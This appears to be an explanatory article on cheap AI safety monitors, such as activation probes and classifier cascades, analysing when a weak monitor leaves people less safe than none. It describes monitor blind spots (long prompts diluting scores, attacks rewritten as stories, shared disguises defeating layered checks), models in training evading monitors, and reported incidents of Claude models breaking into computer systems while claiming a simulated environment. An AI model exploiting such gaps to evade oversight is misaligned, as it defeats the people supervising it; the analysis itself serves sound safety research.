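# When a cheap approximate safety monitor is worse than no monitor

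## What a cheap safety monitor is and what it is compared with

A safety monitor watches an AI system and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour looks unsafe or likely to fail. Companies that run large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, use monitors to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, and increasingly to catch models taking unauthorised actions. Because these models handle enormous numbers of requests, most monitors have to be cheap to run. Cheap monitors are approximate, so they miss some harmful cases and raise alarms over some harmless ones. Such a monitor may still be well worth having, but under some conditions it could leave people less safe than having no monitor.

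*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, which Anthropic ran for a month from December 2025 in a trial on live traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, scored every exchange while the model was still writing its answer. About 5.5% of exchanges scored high enough to go to a second classifier, itself a small language model. The system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe alone would clear about 945,000, the second classifier would score the other 55,000, and the system would flag 500.

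In some systems, the final stage is human review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can pause an answer midway for a separate check of whether the content is harmful. Accounts that reach a set level of risk may then go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to human reviewers.

### Why developers accept approximation

The main reason to use a cheap monitor is money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Smaller checking models cost less but are still expensive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind added 23.7% to its computing costs, while the newer one, which starts with a probe, adds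 roughly 1%.

A probe takes little computation because it reuses a language model's activations. These are long lists of intermediate numbers that the model computes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) and normally discards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

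Developers sometimes use more compute for monitoring. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all the model's tool-using work outside the company, "with significant compute cost".

### The main types

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the weights on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe then has to combine many token scores into one verdict. Averaging the scores over a long document can hide one dangerous paragraph, while taking the maximum can trigger a false alarm over a single stray word. Anthropic's production probe smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens for this reason.

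A weak-model transcript reader is a smaller or older language model that receives the conversation, sometimes including the watched model's written reasoning, and classifies it as harmful or harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared four such readers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The readers needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the computation of the largest model in the family. The researchers assumed an illustrative 0.1% for a probe because the true figure depends on confidential details. A transcript reader can miss harm when the text is misleading. When Anthropic tested new monitors on past incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, the monitors would have missed the most worrying incident because they treated as true the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

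Explanation methods, which report which inputs or internal features produced a model's output, fit this category more loosely. Some, such as LIME and SHAP, change parts of the input and record how the output changes to estimate how much each part contributed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features that are meant to be readable by people. Any of these methods becomes a monitor when someone uses its explanation to decide whether to trust the output. They take less work than a full account of the model's computation, but they can still take a lot. LIME needs many extra runs of the model for a single explanation.

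Most large deployments combine monitors in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little computation screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The total computation is the first stage's plus the second stage's multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation, the second stage uses 25%, and 5% of traffic is passed on, the total is 1.35%. Designs differ in what the first stage can decide. In Anthropic's design, the first stage clears exchanges with low scores and passes those with high scores to the second. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs, so the probe alone decides cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model reviews only the uncertain ones in between. Cascades also work on stored records. In its search for further break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of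 internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms set off by harmful cases, here only 16 of 65, or about 25%.

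All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so whoever sets it has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. Attacks are rare, and the researchers were willing to miss some to avoid disturbing ordinary users.

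AUROC sums up performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the monitor in the table gave only two scores, alarm and no alarm, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.875, which sounds good even though three out of four of its alarms are false. One problem is that AUROC gives credit for performance at false-alarm rates no company would tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider it unreliable at the low rates that matter in practice, and they used a version restricted to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

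Precision also falls sharply as harm gets rarer. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a monitor with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would be right in about one of every 730 alarms.

### Worse than what?

People who call a monitor "worse" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and they often slide between them.

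One comparison is with a perfect monitor, and every real monitor falls short of that. OpenAI reports that its full system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. The cases it missed are a reason to improve the system, but they don't show whether users would be safer with it switched off.

Another comparison is with the best monitor available. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well probes and language models detect high-stakes conversations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best language model detected 55%, though the probe used around a million times less compute than some of the language models. A developer choosing between monitors needs this comparison, but it doesn't show whether the probe is better than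 no monitor.

To tell whether a monitor is worse than none, its results must be compared with the no-monitor baseline, which is the outcome for the same system and the same people without the monitor. Anthropic has published one figure of this kind. Its first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. On that measure the monitor was far better than none, though it required extra computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. But the figure covers only attacks on the model, not what the people around it would have done without the classifiers.

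A monitor can make the outcome less safe if those people read less because of it. Suppose that, without a monitor, a careful reviewer would read all 1,000 exchanges in the table and find 18 of the 20 harmful ones. With the monitor, the reviewer reads only the 65 alarms and can find at most 16. If nobody would have read anything, the same monitor raises the number found from zero to as many as 16. For a service with millions of users, the second case is surely closer to the truth. Human review is a more realistic alternative for smaller and riskier activities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them by hand.

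### The disagreement, and four routes to harm

Defenders of cheap monitors see them as one layer among several. No safeguard is complete, they argue, so any signal better than chance adds something, and a person who finds it useless can ignore it. The formal version of this argument in decision theory is that free information cannot hurt. Layers help most when they miss different cases. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases, independently of each other, together they miss only 4%. Real monitors are never fully independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as a second layer of defence, behind the training meant to make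 a model behave well.

Sceptics reply that a weak signal changes what people do, and that this can do more harm than the signal does good. Reviewers have limited attention and managers have limited budgets. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so some false alarms reduce safety as well as convenience. Anthropic also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been. This wasted some of the monitors' benefit, but it doesn't show that they did harm, since the same environments might have stayed in use without them. To show harm, sceptics would need a case where somebody took less care because the monitor was there.

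So the dispute turns on whether everything else stays the same once a monitor arrives. There are four main ways in which a monitor could do more harm than good:

- False alarms can cost more than the monitor's true alarms save, by using up reviewers' time, dulling their response or blocking useful work.
- People can check less carefully because they think the monitor is checking.
- Whoever is under watch, whether an attacker or a model in training, can learn what the monitor misses and do that instead.
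- A cheap monitor can displace a better safeguard that would otherwise have covered the same cases.

False alarms and relaxed checking call for different kinds of study. A laboratory test can measure how often false alarms occur, but their harm appears in places where people answer alarms all day, such as security teams and hospital wards. Researchers there can count the alarms that staff ignore or answer late, but showing net harm also requires comparing the work with similar work done without the alarms. To detect relaxed checking, researchers need experiments that give the aid to only some people and include cases where the aid is wrong. A benchmark of stored transcripts can't detect relaxed checking because it doesn't involve anyone whose attention could slip.

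A test can show how people or models adapt to a monitor only if they can respond to it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that the attacks in their test data came from people who didn't know about their probes, so the results may not hold against someone targeting the probes directly. Red-teamers, who try to break a system to find its weaknesses, did attack the later production system directly, for more than 1,700 hours. For a model in training, the equivalent test is to train it with and without the monitor and compare what it learns. Anthropic modified a monitor for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Outside the laboratory, records from before and after a monitor's introduction can show whether behaviour shifted to things the monitor misses.

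Displacement is probably the hardest to detect, because the evidence is a check that never happened. In a cascade, researchers can measure it by running the expensive monitor on everything and counting the harmful cases that the cheap one had cleared. An attacker who can reliably get a prompt past the cheap monitor never has to face the expensive one. Measuring displacement across a whole company requires knowing how staff and money would have been used without the cheap monitor, which usually takes internal records or an outside reviewer with access to them.

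## Theory: when a warning signal can do harm

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good published a mathematical proof that free information cannot hurt on average. Someone who makes a free observation before choosing an action does at least as well, on average, as they would without it, and does better if the observation might change their choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to unpublished notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The theorem covers weak signals as well as strong ones, so it seems to imply that a cheap monitor is, on average, no worse than no monitor.

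### Good's theorem

The theorem assumes a person who maximises expected utility. Such a person gives every outcome a number for how good it is, averages the numbers for each action according to how likely the outcomes are, and picks the action with the highest average. Let P(s) be the probability that the world is in state s, for example that an exchange is harmful, and let U(a, s) be the value of action a in that state. Someone without a signal has to pick one action for all cases and expects

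maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

Someone who first sees a signal e can update the probabilities to P(s | e) and pick the best action for that signal. Before the signal arrives, this person expects

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

Since P(s) is the average of P(s | e) over the possible signals, the value without a signal also equals

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

The last two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over signals. As Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the value without a signal is the maximum of an average, the value with one is an average of maxima, and the first is never larger than the second. A person who sees the signal could still take the same action every time and get the same result as without it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each US state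 separately can't end up with less total income than one that applies a single regime nationwide.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 exchanges are harmful, and the monitor raises 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. We assume a loss of 10 units for each harmful exchange let through and 1 unit for each harmless exchange blocked. Without the monitor, the better choice is to let everything through, for a loss of 200, since blocking everything would lose 980. Blocking only the exchanges the monitor flags reduces the loss from 200 to 89, of which 49 comes from false alarms and 40 from the four harmful exchanges it misses.

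Now suppose a harmful exchange causes a loss of only 2 units. Letting everything through loses 40 units. Blocking the flagged exchanges would prevent 32 units of that loss but add 49, so someone who reasons correctly ignores the alarms and loses 40, the same as with no monitor. Someone who blocks every flagged exchange anyway loses 57, which is 17 more than with no monitor.

### What the theorem assumes

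Good's proof is valid, so a monitor can make people worse off on average only if at least one of its assumptions fails. Four of them matter for monitoring:

- The signal is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that this excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- The person reads the signal correctly, which means updating by the rules of probability and then choosing the best action.
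- Nobody else reacts to the signal, and making the observation doesn't change the thing observed.
- The signal replaces nothing. Every action and every other source of information that was available before is still available.

Skyrms illustrates a failure of the third assumption with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to check that it is dry.

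Errors in reading a signal do harm mainly in one direction. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) distinguishes overreaction, where people change their beliefs more than the evidence warrants, from underreaction, where they change them less. The main example is abstract, but its numbers can describe a decision about whether to launch an AI system. Launching gains 20 units if the system is safe and loses 30 if it is unsafe, while holding it back gains nothing, so launching is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is safe exceeds 60%. Before any signal arrives, that chance is 50%.

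Suppose the team adds a weak monitor that catches 22% of unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm. If no alarm sounds, the chance that the system is safe rises to about 56%, so the team should still hold back. A team that overreacts and puts the chance at 62.5% will launch. Because of this false assurance, it loses about 1.7 units per decision on average, even after counting the unsafe systems that the monitor stops. Without the monitor, it would have held every system back and lost nothing.

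Underreacting to a signal is much safer than overreacting. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that someone who underreacts is, on average, never worse off than with no signal. For anyone who overreacts, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision. Underreaction can still make a better monitor less useful than a cruder one, because people may fail to act on its finer distinctions, but both monitors still do at least as well as none.

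When other people react to a monitor, it can do harm even if everyone reasons perfectly. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models a company whose users may attack its computer system. An attacker gains from each attack but is penalized if caught. The company can investigate any user, at a cost. Without a detector, the company investigates users at random, just often enough to make attacking no better than behaving. Users in turn attack just often enough to make investigations worth their cost.

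A detector lets the company investigate alarms first. If the detection rate exceeds a critical value, the attacker's gain divided by the penalty, investigating alarms is enough to deter attackers, and attacks fall. Below that value, the company also has to investigate some users who set off no alarm. Those users look more innocent because they set off no alarm. Investigating them is therefore worth the money only if attacks are more common than they would be without the detector, so attacks rise to that level.

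Suppose an investigation costs 1 unit and saves 10 if it uncovers an attack, and the detector has a 50% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. In the model, 10% of users attack when there is no detector. Adding the detector lowers that share to about 1% if the critical value is 40%, but raises it to about 17% if the critical value is 60%.

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) had already found that a detector pays off only above such a critical detection rate. Both papers also found that the company never loses by having the detector if it sets the threshold optimally for the attackers it faces. The harm comes from a badly set threshold, such as a factory default. Because the models assume that attackers know roughly how the company has set its detector and calculate their response exactly,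 they show that this kind of harm is possible but not how common it is.

### Rare harms and floods of alarms

False alarms violate the assumption that using the signal takes no effort, because someone has to deal with them. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Each day the monitor raises 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,250 is real. If staff can review 500 alarms a day and pick them at random, they find about two harmful requests every five days.

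This is a poor result for a monitor that detects 80% of harmful requests, but having no monitor is far worse. If the same staff reviewed 500 random requests a day, they would find 0.005 harmful ones a day, or one every 200 days. With the monitor, they find about 80 times as many. Any monitor whose detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate helps in this way, because harm is more common among the requests it flags than in the traffic as a whole. Overload alone therefore doesn't make a monitor worse than none. Even if the staff ignored every alarm, they would be no worse off than without a monitor, apart from the cost of running it.

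A monitor can be worse than none if the system automatically blocks every request it flags. The system then stops 8 harmful requests a day and about 10,000 harmless ones. This does more harm than good unless a harmful request does at least 1,250 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Serious help with a biological weapon would easily do that much damage, but an insult almost certainly would not.

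The other way a monitor can do harm is by drawing staff away from a better source of leads. Suppose staff spent each day reviewing 500 user complaints before the monitor was introduced, and one complaint in 250 led to a harmful request, so they found two a day. If managers move them to the monitor's alarms, they find 0.4 a day. They find fewer even though the alarms are a much better guide than chance, because the complaints were a better guide than the alarms.

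Computer security researchers faced this base-rate problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. In the published tests that Axelsson compared with this requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it.

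Axelsson also argued that if most alarms are false, a security officer will learn to ignore them all, even when there are few enough to investigate. This was a conjecture at the time, because he knew of no experiments on it in computer security and relied on studies of settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. If he was right, the monitor's benefit shrinks towards zero. The monitor would do more harm than good only if the habit of ignoring alarms spread to warnings that staff used to take seriously, or if the company gave up some other check because it believed that somebody was answering the alarms.

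False alarms also add up when a monitor checks every step of an AI agent's task. As Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, if each of the n steps in a harmless task independently has probability p of raising a false alarm, the task raises at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. If the steps are not independent, the rate for a ten-step task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer who measures false alarms per step may therefore badly underestimate how many tasks reviewers will have to look at.

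### When relaxed checking outweighs the benefit

Suppose that people working without a monitor catch 60% of harmful cases. Their company installs a monitor that flags 40% of harmful cases, and people deal correctly with every one of those alarms. They also keep looking through the cases that the monitor passes, but perhaps less carefully. If they catch a share r of the harmful cases among these, the total share caught is

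0.4 + 0.6r.

This is lower than the original 60% when r is below one third. So the monitor does harm once people catch fewer than a third of the harmful cases it passes. In general, if people alone catch a share h and the monitor's alarms lead to a share q, the monitor does harm when

r < (h − q) / (1 − q).

This condition can't hold if q is larger than h, however careless people become. Relaxed checking can therefore make a monitor harmful only where people alone would have caught more than the monitor does. A monitor that catches 40% of harmful cases can't do harm this way where people alone would have caught 10%, or where nobody was checking.

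How far people's attention has to slip before the monitor does harm depends on overlap, meaning the share of flagged cases they would have caught anyway. Suppose they would have caught 60% of the flagged cases, the same as their overall rate. Then they would also have caught 60% of the cases the monitor passes, and that rate has to fall by 27 percentage points, to 33%. But suppose the monitor mostly flags blatant cases, of which people would have caught 90%. For their overall rate to be 60%, they would have caught only 40% of the rest, so a fall of 7 points is enough.

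| Share of flagged cases people alone would catch | Share of passed cases people alone would catch | Fall in the second share that cancels the benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 80% | 47 points |
| 60% | 60% | 27 points |
| 90% | 40% | 7 points |
| 100% | 33% | 0 points |

If o is the share of flagged cases that people would have caught anyway, the fall that cancels the benefit is q(1 − o) / (1 − q). The numerator is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches and people would have missed. Two monitors with the same detection rate can therefore leave very different margins for carelessness, and a developer can't tell which margin is wider without finding out what people catch on the same cases. A cheap monitor that has learned to spot obvious signs of harm probably leaves a thin margin, while one that detects signs people can't see, perhaps from a model's activations, could leave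 a wide one. A similar balance applies to monitors that interrupt AI agents, because these interruptions can rescue failing tasks but also disrupt tasks that would have succeeded.

Checking less can make sense for the reviewer. In the example of 1,000 exchanges, 2% are harmful overall, but only 4 of the 935 that set off no alarm are, or about 0.4%. Checking an unflagged exchange is therefore less likely to find harm than checking one at random from the full set, so a reviewer with other work to do has good reason to check less often. Good's theorem can hold for this reviewer, whose utility includes the time saved, even as the number of harmful exchanges caught falls. The theorem applies to the interests of the person making the decision, which may differ from those of the people the monitor is meant to keep safe.

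### Setting the threshold for an alarm and a person

Most evaluations score a monitor on its own, although in many settings a person acts on its alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this arrangement with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. They had in mind cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts an operator, who checks the data and decides what to do. In their model the alarm and the operator are two detectors with "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that both receive imperfect information about the same process and some of the imperfections are common to both.

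Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances the alarm's own detections against its false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold doesn't give the best results for the alarm and the operator together. The best threshold depends on how the operator responds to alarms and how much other work the operator has.

To see why, take a simplified example with 1,000 cases, 20 of them harmful, and three possible alarm thresholds. If the alarm automatically blocks whatever it flags, each missed harmful case counts as 10 units of loss and each false alarm as 1. If a person reviews the alarms instead, assume that the person always recognises a harmful case on reading it.

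| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Cost if the alarm acts alone | Harmful cases found by a reviewer who reads every alarm | Harmful cases found by a reviewer who reads 20 alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 20 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 65 | 89 | 16 | 5 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 215 | 206 | 19 | 2 |

The middle threshold is best for an alarm that triggers action without review. A reviewer with plenty of time finds the most harmful cases with the loose threshold, because careful reading rules out the false alarms. A reviewer who can read only 20 alarms does best with the strict threshold and finds half as many harmful cases with the middle one. If this reviewer could have found six harmful cases a day by other means, the monitor would be better than no monitor at the strict threshold but worse at the middle one.

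People with their own evidence must also decide how much weight to give an alarm. The best strategy is to require less evidence of harm after an alarm than after silence. Earlier research summarised in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that people shift in this direction, but by less than they should. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) also describes a general tendency to underuse diagnostic aids. This resembles the underreaction that Whitmeyer describes, which wastes information but does no harm on average. Underreaction is harmless on average only if people keep gathering their own evidence as carefully as before.

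The gain from adding an alarm may be small. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most a person could gain from an aid that gives only yes-or-no answers. They found that the person and the aid together often do little better than the better detector of the two does alone. When the gain is small, a small lapse in attention is enough to cancel it.

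### Layers that fail together

The argument for using a cheap monitor as one layer among several depends on the layers missing different cases. Two layers that each miss 20% of harmful cases will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same cases. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent layers.

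Two layers can make correlated errors without influencing each other if some cases are hard for both. Suppose 10% of attacks use a disguise that always defeats both layers, and each layer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each layer misses 20% of attacks overall, but about 11% get past both, and nearly all of these use the disguise. An attacker who discovers it gets through every time. The 4% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore least reliable when the layers have learned from similar data or read the same misleading text.

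Correlated errors make a second layer less useful but can't by themselves make it harmful. If an alarm from either layer is enough to stop a case, the two layers together miss no more cases than the better one does. Leaving aside false alarms, a new layer can do harm only if it weakens an older layer that was better than it. This extends the condition for harmful complacency from human reviewers to any older safeguard. Cheap monitors are more likely than expensive ones to meet this condition, because the safeguards around them are more likely to be better than they are.

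In a cascade, by contrast, both stages have to flag a case before anything happens, so a miss by either one lets it through. If each stage alone would miss 20% of harmful cases, and their errors are independent, the cascade misses 36%. If they miss exactly the same cases, it misses only 20%, so correlated errors help here. A company that already runs an expensive monitor on everything, and puts a cheap one in front of it to save money, will probably catch fewer harmful cases than before. A company that couldn't afford to run the expensive monitor on everything may still do far better with the cascade than without it.

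Axelsson asked in 2000 how anyone could be sure that combining security measures would not make a system less secure. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu took up the question by modeling a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders from a network, and an intrusion detector inside the network. They found that at some settings each is worth having alone, but the two together are worth less to the company than one of them. The company's losses include those from attacks and from turning away legitimate users. When the detector already deters attacks, outsiders are less dangerous, so a firewall that blocks many of them may cost more in lost business than it saves. This conflict disappears at the optimal settings, where the detector keeps the threshold it would have had alone and the firewall lets more people in.

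## Laboratory tests of cheap monitors for language models

To apply any of these conditions to a real monitor, a developer needs its detection rate and false-alarm rate. Researchers usually measure these in the laboratory by running the monitor on text labeled harmful or harmless and comparing its scores with the labels. No user is waiting for an answer, nobody reviews the alarms, and a missed attack hurts no one. The tests are quick to repeat, so researchers can compare many monitors on the same examples. But because nobody else is checking those examples, any monitor that catches something looks better than none.

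### Accuracy on labelled examples

Monitors that need little compute do well on these tests. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on conversations written by the language model GPT-4o, then tested them on six datasets of other kinds, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters trained for the task. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run improved its performance significantly.

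Real traffic is probably harder than these datasets. GPT-4o also supplied the test labels, and the researchers dropped examples whose stakes were ambiguous. When they wrote tricky prompts by hand, single words could mislead the probe. It classed a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Conversely, a request for instructions on harassing people could score lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

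In a study of cost-effective classifiers at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. The researchers also tried reusing most of the main model's computation and retraining only its final layer. This method slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the computation required.

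Some public test sets make probes look better than they are. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many of them a probe can predict the label from vocabulary alone. They built six harder datasets from pairs of examples that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the harmful example is a question about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one has "stage money" instead.

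On these datasets, probes became steadily more accurate as the watched model grew. In one family of models, Qwen2.5, the researchers trained probes on a million labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones. The error followed

1 − AUROC ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. Larger models also needed fewer labels. Half of the possible improvement over guessing took about 8,200 labelled examples for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. The gain from doubling varied between model families, from 7% to 24%.

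This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a large model cheaply, but Wu and Wei's formula predicts AUROC, which doesn't determine how many attacks a monitor catches at a threshold a company could use.

### Long inputs

A probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using no long prompts. They then tested the probes on requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares some of their results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job.

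| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest score in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
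| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average score. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned are important, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens together still outweigh those on the request. Taking the highest smoothed score instead catches nearly all the long attacks but raises far more false alarms.

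The researchers' best fix was to compute a weighted average within each ten-token window and take the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google used these findings in the probes it now runs on Gemini.

The first row of the table shows how testing can give false assurance. A developer who had tested the averaging probe only on short prompts would have expected it to catch 86% of attacks, but it caught fewer than 1% on long prompts, and the short-prompt results gave no sign of the problem.

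### Cascades

Cheap monitors are more useful when a better monitor checks their alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' probes caught far more high-stakes conversations at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% than at 1%. Those rates would be intolerable if every alarm interrupted a user, but if each alarm just sends the conversation to a language model to check, a false alarm only wastes some computation.

McKenzie and colleagues sent a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters only the 40% of conversations about which the probe was least certain. The probe and language model together did as well as running the language model on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues cut computing costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance by putting a cheap monitor in front of their most expensive classifier. Some of their cascades even did slightly better than the expensive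 classifier alone, probably because the cheap monitor cleared harmless prompts that the expensive one would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this advantage may disappear if attackers look for prompts that the cheap monitor reliably passes.

Kramár and colleagues got a lower error from a probe that referred 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash than from either monitor alone. Combining the two this way could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The two monitors had different weaknesses. Flash raised false alarms on 14% of harmless security questions, twice the probe's rate. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

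In a cascade, a first stage that uses little computation can also make a stronger second stage practical, rather than displacing it. Anthropic's first classifiers judged a user's messages and the model's answers separately, so they could miss a harmful answer in which agreed code words stood for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but took 50% more computation, which became practical once a lighter first stage was clearing most of the traffic.

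### How a high AUROC can go with few detections

AUROC compares every harmful example with every harmless one, but at a low false-alarm rate only the highest-scoring harmless examples determine where the threshold goes. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless examples score higher than every harmful one, and the other 92 score lower than every harmful one. Each harmful example then outranks 92% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be higher than some of those top eight scores, and therefore higher than every harmful example's score, so the monitor catches nothing.

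Gao measured this gap for real probes. One test used the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. In another, the monitors had to predict, before a small language model answered a request, whether it would refuse. For each test, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used only activations and one that used both. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless examples to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

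| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% limit | Detection rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes conversations | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes conversations | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| High-stakes conversations | Both | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Future refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Future refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 78% |
| Future refusals | Both | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |

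The combined monitors, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, caught only 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% limit. Before looking at these results, Gao had set 80% as the minimum for a useful alarm, and neither monitor reached it. AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between monitors. The three monitors for high-stakes conversations had almost the same AUROC, but the best caught 26 percentage points more than the worst at the 5% limit.

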